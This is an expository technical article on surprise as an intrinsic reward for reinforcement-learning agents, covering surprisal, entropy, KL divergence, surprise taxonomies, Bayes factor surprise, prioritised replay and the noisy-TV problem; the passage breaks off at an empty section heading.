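# Surprise as a learning signal for artificial agents: information-theoretic measures, rewards and failures

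## Agents, rewards and the measurement of information

In research on artificial agents, surprise is a number that measures either how far an observation departs from the agent's prediction or how much it changes the agent's beliefs. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed an influential early form of artificial curiosity in the early 1990s, and researchers have since used such numbers as rewards so that agents explore even when they receive no other reward. This work draws on reinforcement learning, which studies agents that learn from reward, and on information theory, which provides the units for measuring surprise.

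### The agent and its return

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes an action in an environment at each time step. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and returns a reward, which is a single number. The agent may see the whole state or only a partial observation of it, such as a camera image.

The agent's policy is its rule for acting: for each state, a probability for each action. To learn is to change the policy so that it brings a higher discounted return,

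G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards at successive steps and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives a hundred steps from now adds about 0.37 to the return, and a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 100. Chance plays a part in what happens, so the agent maximises the expected value of G.

Many agents also have a forecast model, which assigns a probability to each possible next observation, given what the agent has seen so far and the action it is about to take. An agent can learn a good policy without one, but measures of surprise use these forecasts or the beliefs behind them.

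### Sparse rewards and the added bonus

Normally a person designs the reward to express a task. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) calls such a reward extrinsic and gives the score of a game and the distance to a goal as examples. An extrinsic reward works well when it comes often, but when it comes rarely, the agent has almost nothing to learn from. Suppose a reward requires twenty correct moves in a row, each chosen from four options. An agent that moves at random succeeds about once in a trillion attempts (4²⁰ is roughly 1.1 × 10¹²), and until it succeeds, every policy it has tried has the same return of zero.

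The usual test case is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari 2600 game whose first level has 24 rooms and in which the player must carry out a long series of actions before scoring any points. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) cites a score of 0 after 200 million frames of training for DQN, a neural network that estimates the return of each action. DQN explored by the ε-greedy rule, usually taking the action with the highest estimate but taking a random one with a small probability ε. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2016) reports that most published agents of the time also averaged close to zero.

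An intrinsic reward is one that the agent computes from its own experience. Aubret and colleagues use Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frederic Kaplan's definition, which requires the reward to depend on comparing pieces of information, regardless of their meaning. Hunger counts as extrinsic under this definition, even though it arises within the animal, because it serves a fixed outcome, food. A robot's reward for a full battery is extrinsic for the same reason.

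The common way to use an intrinsic reward is to add it to the extrinsic one:

total reward = extrinsic reward + β × intrinsic reward

Aubret and colleagues put a separate weight on each term, but only the ratio of the weights matters, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of policies. If β = 0, the agent is rewarded only for its task, and if there is no extrinsic reward, it only explores. In the twenty-move example, an agent that gets a small bonus for each state it hasn't visited before can start learning after the first correct move, instead of only after the twentieth.

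Bellemare and colleagues tried this on Montezuma's Revenge with a bonus that shrinks as the agent sees similar screens more often, and reported quick progress. A later comparison, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), gave several bonuses to the same underlying learner and averaged five runs of each. The ε-greedy agent did poorly, the other strategies consistently reached 2,500 points, and the bonus of Bellemare and colleagues reached 5,000 within 200 million frames. The experimenters tuned each method on the same game they scored it on, which inflates the results. Every method also beat its originally published score, mostly because the new learner was stronger than the old ones. The bonus therefore accounts for only part of the totals, though the gap to ε-greedy is still large.

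A bonus can also lead an agent away from a reward it has already found. In *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning*, one room of the game had a reward at a dead end. After collecting it once, the agent kept getting stuck there for several episodes, until the novelty bonus eventually led it in the opposite direction.

The standard theory assumes a fixed reward for a given state and action, but an intrinsic reward changes as the agent learns, because a room is new only on the first visit. Strictly, the "state" on which the reward depends must therefore include the agent's own memory. The change is mostly desirable, since a bonus that never faded could keep pulling the agent away from its task. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) shows the intended pattern on Montezuma's Revenge, with an intrinsic reward based on how much the agent's predictions are improving. The reward decayed as the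 agent used up what it could reach, then spiked at around 20 million steps, when the agent entered a region it had never seen.

### Surprisal, entropy, divergence and mutual information

Rewarding surprise requires a scale to measure it. The scale in use goes back to *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), in which Shannon wanted to measure how much information a source of messages produces.

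Take a forecast q that gave probability q(o) to the observation o that then arrived. The surprisal of o, also known as Shannon surprise, is

surprisal(o) = −log₂ q(o)

and its unit, with logarithms to base 2, is the bit. Shannon put the frequency of the letter E in English at 0.12 and that of W at 0.02. For a reader who knows only these frequencies, an E has a surprisal of 3.06 bits and a W one of 5.64 bits. A reader who also takes the preceding letters into account makes different forecasts and gets different surprisals from the same text. Surprisal belongs to an observation together with a forecast, never to the observation alone.

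Surprisal is defined with a logarithm because the probabilities of independent events multiply, while a sensible measure of surprise should add. A fair coin landing heads has a surprisal of 1 bit, a fair die showing four has 2.585 bits, and the two together, with probability 1/12, have 3.585 bits. Apart from the choice of unit, the logarithm is the only continuous function of probability that behaves this way. Shannon also gave the practical argument that two punched cards should hold twice as much information as one. Additivity suits reinforcement learning too, where the return is a sum over steps. If the agent updates its forecast after each observation, the surprisals of the individual steps add up to the surprisal of the whole sequence.

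An observation has a surprisal of zero if the forecast gave it probability 1. Surprisal grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero, so a forecaster should not assign zero probability to anything that can happen.

Entropy is the expected surprisal when the forecast is the true distribution p itself:

H(p) = −Σ p(o) log₂ p(o)

A coin that lands heads three times in four has an entropy of 0.811 bits, against 1 bit for a fair coin. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain, and for n possible outcomes it is highest, at log₂ n, when all are equally likely. Shannon derived the formula from three requirements: the measure should vary continuously with the probabilities, grow with the number of equally likely outcomes, and stay the same whether a choice is made in one step or several. In his example, three outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 have an entropy of 1.459 bits.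 The total is the same if one first chooses between two equally likely options (1 bit) and then, half of the time, chooses again with odds of two to one (0.918 bits, weighted by 1/2). Only the entropy formula, up to a choice of unit, meets all three requirements, though Shannon thought its uses were a better justification for it.

Forecasts are rarely perfect. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the expected extra surprisal from forecasting with q when the truth is p:

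D(p‖q) = Σ p(o) log₂ [p(o) / q(o)]

An agent that treats the three-in-four coin as fair has an average surprise of 1 bit per toss. With the correct probabilities it would average 0.811 bits, so the divergence is 0.189 bits. Average surprise is the sum of a part due to noise and a part due to the model's error. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. It isn't symmetric, since an agent that treats a fair coin as a three-in-four coin has a divergence of 0.208 bits rather than 0.189.

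The same formula measures the distance between two beliefs. If an agent thinks a key is equally likely to be in any of four rooms and then finds it, the divergence of its new belief from its old one is log₂ 4, or 2 bits.

Mutual information measures how much, on average, observing one quantity Y reduces the entropy of another quantity X:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains in X, on average, once Y is known. Let a door be open or shut with equal probability, and let a sensor read it correctly nine times in ten. Before the reading the entropy is 1 bit, afterwards it is 0.469 bits, and the mutual information is 0.531 bits. Mutual information is symmetric, so the door carries as much information about the reading as the reading does about the door. For independent quantities it is zero. It is also itself a KL divergence, between the joint distribution of X and Y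 and the distribution they would have if they were independent.

A single reading can raise the agent's entropy. Suppose the agent was already 90% confident that the door was open, and the same sensor reads "shut". The agent should now consider open and shut equally likely, so its entropy rises from 0.469 bits to 1 bit. It has learned something but become less certain. Averaged over both possible readings, its entropy still falls, to about 0.26 bits, and Shannon proved that this average can never exceed the entropy before the reading.

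### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

Very different situations can have the same entropy of 1 bit. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Someone who knows no Swahili gives each answer a probability of one half, as for the coin. A dictionary can settle what the word means, but no available source of information can settle how the next toss will land.

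Uncertainty is epistemic, or reducible, if more data would remove it, and aleatoric, or irreducible, if no amount of data would. A single forecast probability does not distinguish the two. Hüllermeier and Waegeman consider a coin whose bias is unknown, with every possible bias equally probable. Averaging over the biases gives a probability of 1/2 for heads, the same as for a coin known to be fair. The two cases differ only in the belief about the bias, which is spread over all possible values for the unknown coin and concentrated on one value for the fair coin. An agent that keeps only the forecast therefore cannot tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart.

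The line between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on the set-up. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example in which two classes of data points overlap when only one feature is measured, so the class of some points stays uncertain however many examples one collects. Measuring a second feature separates the classes, which shows that the apparent chance was due to a missing measurement. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) makes the related point that whether uncertainty is reducible depends heavily on what one counts as knowledge. According to *Machine Learning* (2025), machine-learning researchers usually use "epistemic uncertainty" more narrowly, to mean uncertainty about a model's parameters after training, which more training data would reduce.

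The labels "reducible" and "irreducible" make sense for an agent's uncertainty once we specify what the agent can observe and which hypotheses it can consider. A pattern that its sensors cannot detect, or that its model is too simple to represent, will look like noise to it however long it watches.

### Four buttons

For example, an agent faces four buttons, each with its own lamp. Pressing a button either lights its lamp or leaves it dark, and no button gives an extrinsic reward.

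- Button A always lights its lamp, and the agent knows this.
- Button B tosses a coin that the agent knows to be fair. Heads lights the lamp.
- Button C has fixed wiring, either always on or always off. The agent gives each possibility a probability of one half.
- Button D tosses a coin of unknown bias, and heads lights the lamp. The bias stays the same from press to press, and the agent's prior is uniform: every probability of heads from 0 to 1 is equally plausible to it.

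The agent can press the buttons any number of times, and it remembers the outcomes. Before the first press, it forecasts even odds for each of B, C and D. Which button is worth pressing, and how many times?

How to measure surprise depends on what one wants to know. Surprisal and prediction error measure how wrong the forecast was. Prediction error is the distance, usually squared, between the predicted observation and the actual one. Other measures compare the agent before and after the observation to find how much it learned, either by how far its beliefs moved or by how much its predictions improved. The two kinds of measure can give completely different results. For example, an agent watching a screen of endless random static, called the "noisy TV" in the literature, will keep making wrong forecasts without learning anything.

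*Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Achiam and Sastry, 2017) defines surprise as the KL divergence of the environment's true transition probabilities from those of the agent's learned model. An agent cannot compute this because it does not know the true probabilities, so the paper derives two approximations: surprisal, which measures how wrong the model's prediction was, and learning progress, which measures how much the model improves over a number of updates. Both led to efficient exploration on several hard benchmarks. Surprisal, which takes less computation, also outperformed other heuristics on a wide range of tasks.

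## Shannon surprise and prediction error

For an agent with history h that takes action a, the surprisal of the next observation o is −log q(o | h, a), where q(o | h, a) is the probability the agent's model gave o. Surprisal depends only on this probability, not on how the model spread the rest over other observations. It also takes little computation. Many forecast models are neural networks trained to minimize average surprisal, so an agent that trains such a model has already computed its surprise.

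Other agents predict a single image or feature vector, without a probability, and use prediction error instead of surprisal. Squared prediction error is a special case of surprisal.

### Squared error under a Gaussian forecast

Suppose the observation is a real number and the forecast is a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ². The forecast gives o the density

q(o) = (1/√(2πσ²)) · exp(−(o − μ)² / 2σ²)

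Minus the natural logarithm of this density is the surprisal in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits):

surprisal(o) = (o − μ)² / 2σ² + ½ ln(2πσ²)

If σ is the same for every forecast, the last term is constant and the other is proportional to the squared error. For an observation of N numbers with independent errors of equal variance, the squared error becomes the squared distance between the observed and forecast vectors, and the constant term becomes (N/2) ln(2πσ²). Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, credit this link between Shannon surprise and squared error to a 2017 paper by Pathak and colleagues on curiosity-driven exploration. An agent that measures surprise by squared error therefore behaves as if it made Gaussian forecasts and were always equally sure of them.

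The assumption of a fixed variance can be badly wrong. Suppose an agent predicts that a thermometer will read 20 °C, and it reads 22 °C. The squared error is 4 however confident the forecast was, but the surprisal is 8.23 nats if the forecast was Gaussian with a σ of 0.5 °C, and 2.43 nats if σ was 4 °C. With a fixed variance, a two-degree drift in a laboratory controlled by a thermostat counts the same as a two-degree change in a draughty corridor where such changes happen every hour.

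Predicting the variance along with the mean reduces the effect of noise on an agent's surprise but does not remove it. When the mean is right, the expected squared error equals the variance of the noise, so it rises from 1 to 100 as the standard deviation rises from 1 to 10. The expected surprisal of a forecast with the right mean and variance is ½ ln(2πeσ²), which rises only from 1.42 to 3.72 nats over the same range.

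A Gaussian forecast also has only one peak. If a ball always rolls to −1 or +1 with equal probability, the prediction with the lowest average squared error is 0, where the ball never stops, and the squared error is 1 on every trial. If the ball ever stopped at 0, the squared error would be zero, so an unprecedented event would count as no surprise. A forecast with peaks at −1 and +1 would give that event a high surprisal.

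### Units and encodings

For a continuous observation, q(o) is a probability density (probability per unit of the scale), which can exceed 1 and make the surprisal negative. A Gaussian forecast with σ = 0.1 has a density of 3.99 at its mean, so an observation exactly there has a surprisal of −2.0 bits. Discrete observations never have a negative surprisal, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

Surprisal also depends on the unit of measurement. If the agent switches from metres to centimetres, every density shrinks by a factor of 100 and every surprisal grows by log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, though the agent knows as much as before. The shift grows with the number of values in the observation, so rescaling the pixels of an 84 × 84 greyscale image from 0–1 to 0–255 adds about 56,000 bits.

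Adding the same constant to the surprise of every observation doesn't change their ranking, or which policy is best if all episodes have the same length. But it can change the best policy if the agent can end an episode. For example, an agent that gets −2 bits per step with forecasts in metres gains by finishing early, while the same forecasts in centimetres would give it 4.64 bits per step, so it would gain by continuing.

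An encoding that stretches the scale unevenly also changes how observations rank by surprisal. If x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, every value has a density of 1 and a surprisal of 0. If the sensor reports x² instead, the reading has a density of 1/(2x) and a surprisal of log₂(2x), so an x of 0.9 (+0.85 bits) becomes more surprising than an x of 0.1 (−2.32 bits).

Rounding the readings to bins of width Δ gives true probabilities and removes the negative values, but the surprisal then includes a term of about −log₂ Δ, so a finer sensor raises the surprisal of every reading. Squared error also depends on how the readings are encoded. Changing metres to centimetres multiplies it by 10,000, and in a raw image it counts every pixel equally, so a flickering background can outweigh a key that has disappeared. With either measure, the choice of encoding is therefore part of the definition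 of the reward.

### Noise and model error

Let p be the true distribution of the next observation, given everything the agent has observed, and let q be the agent's forecast. Observations arrive with probabilities p, so the expected surprisal is −Σ p(o) log q(o), also known as the cross-entropy. Writing log q as log p − log (p/q) gives

−Σ p(o) log q(o) = −Σ p(o) log p(o) + Σ p(o) log [p(o) / q(o)]

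or, in words,

expected surprisal = entropy of the true outcome + KL divergence from truth to forecast

The entropy is noise that would remain even if the agent had a perfect model. The divergence is model error, and it is the only part that learning can reduce, at best to zero.

Squared error splits in the same way. If the observation has true mean m and variance s², and the agent predicts μ, the expected squared error is s² + (m − μ)². An average squared error of 4 can come from predicting the mean exactly when the variance is 4, or from a prediction that is off by 2 when there is no noise.

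For continuous observations, only the entropy (the noise term) depends on the units, and only it can be negative. A change of encoding multiplies p and q by the same factor at each point, and the factor cancels in the ratio p/q. Model error is therefore the same in metres and centimetres.

The agent observes only the sum. It would need p to compute either term, and if it knew p, it would have nothing left to learn. The four buttons from the previous section show how much the agent misses by observing only the sum. The table gives the surprisal of the first two presses, in bits.

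| Button | First press | Second press |
|---|---|---|
| A: always lights, as the agent knows | 0 | 0 |
| B: coin known to be fair | 1 | 1 |
| C: fixed wiring, always on or always off | 1 | 0 |
| D: coin of unknown bias | 1 | 0.585 if the result repeats, 1.585 if it differs |

The figures for D come from updating the uniform prior. If θ is the coin's probability of heads, the probability of two heads in a row is the average of θ² over the prior, or 1/3, and the probability of one head is the average of θ, or 1/2. So after one head, the agent expects another with probability (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3. The surprisal of the second flip is log₂ 1.5 bits if it matches the first and log₂ 3 bits if it differs.

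The first press of B, C or D produces the same one bit of surprise, but the source of that bit differs in each case. For B, the whole bit is noise. For C, the outcome was already fixed, so the entropy is zero and the whole bit is model error, which one press removes.

For D the split depends on the coin. If heads has a true probability of 0.9, noise makes up 0.469 bits and model error 0.531. On the second press, the expected surprisal falls to 0.765 bits, of which 0.296 is model error. If D's coin is fair, the agent's initial even odds were right by luck, and its expected surprisal rises to 1.085 bits on the second press because either result of the first toss moves the forecast away from even odds.

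In the long run, an agent rewarded with surprisal does best to press button B, which yields one bit per press forever, even though the agent can learn nothing from it. The reward from D settles at the entropy of its coin, which averages 0.721 bits over the uniform prior. A and C yield nothing after the first press.

### Eighteen definitions of surprise

Surprisal and squared error are only two of the quantities called surprise. In *Surprise and novelty in the brain*, Modirshanechi, Becker and Brea (2023) warn that "surprise" and "novelty" refer to different quantities in different studies, so the studies may not concern the same brain functions. The 2022 taxonomy puts 18 definitions of surprise into one framework. In it, a hidden parameter determines how likely each observation is, and the agent holds a belief about the parameter's value. The agent also assumes that, with probability p_c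 at each step, the parameter changes to a new value drawn from the agent's prior.

The 18 definitions come from ten measures. Seven have two versions, depending on whether the agent allows for a change at the current step. In experiments with changing environments, people seem to leave the chance of such a change out of their predictions but include it when they revise their beliefs. Confidence-corrected surprise also has two versions, which differ in their choice of prior, and the other two measures have one each.

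Modirshanechi and colleagues classify surprise measures in two ways. The technical classification is based on how much of the agent's belief the calculation requires. Observation-mismatch measures need only a point prediction, probabilistic-mismatch measures need the probability of what happened, and belief-mismatch measures need the whole belief. The conceptual classification is based on what each measure quantifies.

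| Measure | What it measures | Technical class | Conceptual class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error; squared error | Distance between predicted and actual observation | Observation | Prediction |
| Unsigned reward prediction error | Distance between expected and actual reward | Observation | Prediction |
| Shannon surprise (surprisal) | Minus the log of the observation's probability | Probability | Prediction |
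| State prediction error | One minus the observation's probability | Probability | Prediction |
| Bayes factor surprise | Probability under the prior, divided by probability under the current belief | Probability | Change-point detection |
| Confidence-corrected surprise | Divergence of the current belief from what the observation alone would suggest | Belief | Confidence correction |
| Bayesian surprise | Change in the belief about the parameter | Belief | Information gain |
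| Postdictive surprise | Change in the forecast of observations | Belief | Information gain |
| Minimised free energy | An upper bound on surprisal, computed with an approximate belief | Belief | Prediction |

Earlier work in neuroscience divided surprise into only two groups, "puzzlement" and "enlightenment". Enlightenment corresponds to information gain, and the taxonomy splits puzzlement into the other three classes. An unexpected snowfall can surprise someone because the morning's forecast was wrong, which is puzzlement, or because they must now trust the forecast less, which is enlightenment.

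Experiments can test which definition fits human surprise, but some experiments cannot tell certain definitions apart. In the taxonomy, two measures are indistinguishable if one is a strictly increasing function of the other for every belief and every observation. Any curve that relates pupil dilation to one measure can then be converted into a curve for the other that fits the data equally well. State prediction error is always indistinguishable from surprisal, since it equals 1 − exp(−surprisal) when surprisal is in nats. Squared error is indistinguishable from surprisal for Gaussian forecasts with a fixed variance, but not in general for discrete outcomes.

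Unlike surprisal, squared error depends partly on how a forecast spreads its probability over the outcomes that did not happen. With three possible outcomes, each coded as a vector with a single 1, the forecasts (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) both give the first outcome a surprisal of 1 bit. If that outcome occurs, their squared errors are 0.5 and 0.375.

Other pairs of measures coincide only under certain conditions. Bayes factor surprise is indistinguishable from surprisal if the prior makes all observations equally probable. This condition holds for 11 of the 13 types of task that Modirshanechi and colleagues list from the literature. Experiments using those 11 types cannot determine which of the two measures the brain responds to, however many participants take part.

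Two measures that rank observations identically can still favour different behaviour when used as rewards, because an agent adds its rewards up and a strictly increasing function can change which sum is larger. For example, one observation with a probability of 1/1024 has a surprisal of 10 bits, while three observations with a probability of 1/2 each have a total of 3 bits. The state prediction error is 0.999 for the single observation and 1.5 for the three together. An agent rewarded with surprisal would therefore prefer the single rare observation, while an agent rewarded with state prediction error would prefer the three more likely ones. Squared error under a fixed Gaussian variance is safer in this respect, because it differs from surprisal only by a constant factor and a constant shift.

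### Unlikely and unexpected

*Balancing New Against Old Information* (Faraji, Preuschoff and Gerstner, 2016) introduces confidence-corrected surprise. It argues that surprisal fails to distinguish unlikely events from unexpected ones. If a driver parks at a shopping mall next to a green BMW X3 with a 5 on its number plate, that exact event was extremely unlikely, but the driver isn't surprised because they had no expectation about the neighbouring car. The BMW would surprise the driver in a company car park where the same small red car stands in that place every morning.

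Their measure is the KL divergence from the agent's current belief π to the belief p̂ that an observer with a flat prior would form from the new observation alone:

S = D(π ‖ p̂)

Confidence-corrected surprise grows with commitment, defined as the negative entropy of π. In one example, colleagues wait to hear which of four candidates will become chief executive. One colleague gives the first candidate a weight of 0.75 and the second 0.25. Another has no opinion and gives each candidate 0.25. If the second candidate wins, the surprisal is 2 bits for both colleagues, but confidence-corrected surprise is 1.19 bits higher for the committed one. This gap equals the difference between the entropies of their beliefs.

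Subtracting the expected surprisal from the actual one also deals with the parked car, so the examples do not quite prove that a new measure is necessary. If a million cars are equally likely to be there, the actual and expected surprisal are both 19.9 bits, and the difference is zero. The confidence correction also does not always agree with intuition. Suppose one agent is sure that a coin's probability of heads lies between 0.45 and 0.55, and another considers every value from 0 to 1 equally plausible. When the coin lands heads, the confidence-corrected surprise is 3.32 bits for the informed agent and 0.44 bits for the ignorant one. The informed agent is more "surprised" at every toss, and its surprise increases the better it knows the coin. Used as a reward, this measure would draw an agent to noise that it already understands.

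Faraji and colleagues intended the measure for deciding how far an observation should change the agent's beliefs. Their learning rule changes the belief so that the same observation would be less surprising if it came again, and the agent doesn't need to know how often the environment changes.

### How much to learn from a surprising observation

A large surprise can mean that the world has changed, so old data are misleading, or that something unusual has happened in an unchanged world, so the one observation should count for little. Liakoni, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise*, illustrate this with a friend who walks from her office to a café every day. Her arrival time varies a little with traffic and workload. Then a new bridge opens and she starts to arrive much earlier. Someone who only sees her arrive must work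 out whether to average the new time with the old ones or start afresh.

They use the same model of abrupt changes as the taxonomy. The Bayes factor surprise of an observation y is

S = P(y under the prior) / P(y under the current belief)

which compares how well "something has changed" and "nothing has changed" explain y. After each observation, exact Bayesian inference gives a mixture of two beliefs:

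new belief = (1 − γ) × (old belief updated with y) + γ × (prior updated with y)

The adaptation rate γ (not the discount factor, which has the same symbol) is

γ = mS / (1 + mS), with m = p_c / (1 − p_c)

The weight γ is the probability that a change has just occurred, given y. By Bayes' rule, it equals p_c P(y under the prior) / [p_c P(y under the prior) + (1 − p_c) P(y under the current belief)]. Dividing the numerator and denominator by (1 − p_c) P(y under the current belief) gives the formula. If S = 1, the observation provides no evidence for or against a change, so γ equals p_c.

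Suppose button D's coin may be swapped for a new one before any press, with probability p_c = 0.1. The agent has a belief like the one it would hold after eight lit lamps in a row if no swap were possible, so it gives a dark lamp a probability of 0.1, compared with 0.5 under the prior. If the lamp then stays dark, S = 5, m = 1/9, and γ = 5/14, or about 0.36.

If swaps were impossible, the agent's probability that the next lamp will light would fall from 0.90 to 0.82. If it discarded its past entirely, the probability would fall to 0.33. The mixture of the two gives 0.65. If swaps were ten times rarer, with p_c = 0.01, the same observation would give a γ of only 0.05, and the agent would attribute the dark lamp to chance.

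The logarithm of S is the surprisal of y under the current belief minus its surprisal under the prior. For the coin, the prior gives both outcomes a surprisal of 1 bit, so S and surprisal rank them in the same order. The rankings can differ when the prior favours some observations over others. Suppose the friend arrives at three in the morning, which has a probability of 0.01 under both the current belief and the prior, since no bridge would explain it. On another day she arrives twenty minutes early, which has a probability of 0.05 under the current belief but 0.5 under the prior. The night-time arrival has the higher surprisal, 6.6 bits against 4.3, but its Bayes factor surprise is only 1, against 10 for the early arrival. With p_c = 0.1, γ is 0.10 for the night-time arrival and 0.53 for the early one, so the agent should learn less from the night-time arrival.

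The formula is exact only if the agent uses the true p_c and prior. Each observation adds another possible moment of change, so the memory and computing time that exact inference needs per step grow in proportion to the length of the history. Liakoni and colleagues derive three approximations that keep γ and need only constant memory and time per step.

One test had the algorithms estimate the mean of a Gaussian, which jumped at random times, under five noise levels and six rates of change. In the two settings shown in detail, a particle filter that tracks 20 sampled histories of changes came very close to exact inference. An approximation that mixes the logarithms of the two beliefs, instead of the beliefs themselves, did too.

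A simpler rule discounts old data at a constant rate. That rate had to be a compromise, because a rate fast enough to follow a jump is too fast for the stable periods between jumps. The learning rule of Faraji and colleagues did well just after a change but had large errors later, because it keeps the belief from narrowing below a minimum width.

These results concern small models with explicit beliefs. Neural networks have no such beliefs to reset, so researchers scale each update by some other measure of surprise. Kini and Davay (2026), in *Deep Intrinsic Surprise-Regularized Control (DISRC)*, scaled a DQN agent's updates using the distance between the network's encoding of a state and a moving reference point. They reported faster and more consistent learning than plain DQN, but on only two small grid worlds.

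### Which experiences to replay

Many agents store their past transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and train on random samples from the store. Prioritised experience replay, which Schaul and colleagues introduced in 2016, samples surprising transitions more often. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual form:

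P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σ pₖ^α

where pᵢ is the priority of transition i and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly priorities count. With priorities of 4 and 1, the agent samples the two transitions in a ratio of 4 to 1 if α = 1, 2 to 1 if α = 0.5, and equally often if α = 0.

The standard priority of a transition is its absolute temporal-difference error plus a small constant, which ensures that every transition can still be sampled. The temporal-difference error is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the agent's estimate of the current state's value. The priority therefore measures unsigned reward prediction error, so a transition with a surprising observation can still have a low priority if its value matched the agent's estimate. Oversampling some transitions biases the estimates, so the agent corrects for this by making smaller updates for those transitions.

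Yamani, Williams and MacDonald (2026), in *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration*, studied agents that learn from camera images and prioritized their experiences by the sum of surprise and novelty instead of by temporal-difference error. Surprise is the squared error of a learned model that predicts the network's encoding of the next image. Novelty measures how poorly the network reconstructs the current image. They compared this priority with uniform sampling and several other schemes on five simulated control tasks, with five seeds per task, for a million steps. It did better than the alternatives on four tasks. On the fifth, in which a two-legged "cheetah" has to run, temporal-difference error did best and the new priority came close behind.

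Novelty alone beat surprise alone on most tasks, and on the cheetah task, adding surprise to the reward made the agent perform worse. The paper doesn't establish why. One possible reason is that the method adds its terms without weights, so the share of surprise depends on the arbitrary scale of the encoding. Another is that prediction error is partly noise, and a transition with a random outcome keeps a high priority however often the agent replays it. Yamani and colleagues similarly object that temporal-difference error in continuous control can fluctuate widely even for transitions the agent has learned well.

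The evidence from language models is also mixed. A model that learns one task after another tends to forget the earlier ones, and replaying some of the old text reduces this forgetting. In *SuRe*, Hazard, Fountas and colleagues (2025) stored 2% of the data for replay, keeping the sequences with the highest average surprisal per token. They call this quantity "Bayesian surprise", but their formula is ordinary surprisal and doesn't measure a change in belief.

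On a benchmark of 15 datasets, the rule did better than random replay. It beat the best earlier method by up to 5 percentage points of accuracy when combined with a slowly moving average of the trained weights. But two earlier comparisons, one in reinforcement learning (2018) and one with language models (2022), found that choosing by surprise did poorly, worse than choosing at random.

Hazard and colleagues argue that high-surprisal sequences have large gradients, so a small store of them approximates what the old data would contribute to training. Mislabelled examples also have large gradients, and their surprisal stays high because there is nothing in them to learn. An earlier method, InfoRS, addressed this by keeping a surprising example only if, after an update, the model could predict its label well.

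## Prediction error as a reward

An agent that uses prediction error as its reward repeats the same cycle at every step:

1. The agent chooses an action, and its model predicts the next observation.
2. The agent acts and receives the actual observation.
3. The distance between the two, or the surprisal of the actual one, becomes the intrinsic reward.
4. The policy trains on the reward, which makes large errors more frequent. The model trains on the same observation, which makes the error smaller next time.

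The reward fades wherever the model can learn. Suppose the prediction for a certain corridor is off by 2, and each visit removes a tenth of the remaining gap. The squared error is 4 on the first visit, 0.49 after ten visits and 0.06 after twenty. Endless visits would give the agent a total reward of only about 21, so it gets more by going somewhere it predicts badly. But if a flickering light in the corridor adds noise with a variance of 1 to every observation, each visit gives an average reward of at least 1, and the total grows without limit.

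Schmidhuber (1991), in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, proposed rewarding a controller when its world model's predictions were wrong. Part of the model network learned to forecast the network's own error, and the controller looked for actions that would raise this forecast. As the model improved, the reward for familiar situations would fall, and the controller would get "bored" and seek situations it could not yet predict. Schmidhuber (2010) dates the idea to 1990. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) says that the 1991 paper did not implement the idea, although Schmidhuber refers to an implementation in that paper.

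He soon identified two faults in this reward in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991). In a partly random environment, the controller will concentrate on what no model can predict. The reward also doesn't distinguish what is easy to learn from what is very hard, though an efficient learner would start with the easy parts. He therefore rewarded changes in the reliability of the predictions instead, an early form of learning progress. Many later designs for neural networks nevertheless went back to the raw error because it took much less computation.

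### A reward that keeps changing

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms estimate the value of each state from past rewards. When the reward is prediction error, these estimates soon go out of date. Errors also vary in size between environments and during training, so a weight β that suits one environment or stage may not suit another.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, identify two causes of this drift in the reward. One is that the model improves, as intended. The other is that, if the agent predicts learned features instead of raw observations, those features also change, which only makes learning harder. The researchers divided each reward by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the discounted sum of rewards to keep the scale steady. They also typically ran 128 copies of the environment in parallel, which made training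 much more stable.

The end of an episode causes a different problem. An ordinary return stops at "game over", and squared error is never negative, so an agent can collect more reward simply by staying alive. In some games that is enough for a high score. According to Burda and colleagues, a reward of +1 for every step alive works in the Atari game Breakout, in which the player keeps a ball in the air to knock out bricks. They therefore let the return continue past the end of the game. Dying then only returns the agent to the opening screen, where it gets little reward because it has seen that screen so often.

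A continuing return also makes the agent less cautious. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, imagine a player who attempts a tricky manoeuvre to reach a secret room. If a game over reduces all future reward to zero, the attempt may look too costly, when its real cost is having to replay the opening. The extrinsic return still has to stop at game over, or the agent could collect an early reward, die on purpose and start again. Because a return is a sum, the agent can estimate the two parts separately and add them:

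V(s) = V_E(s) + V_I(s)

where V_E is the expected extrinsic return within the episode and V_I the expected intrinsic return across episodes. Each part can have its own discount factor. On Montezuma's Revenge, continuing the intrinsic return led agents to more rooms, both with and without the game's own score in the reward. The separate estimates brought no gain by themselves. When both returns stopped at game over, a single estimate did slightly better.

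### Surprisal in place of the true divergence

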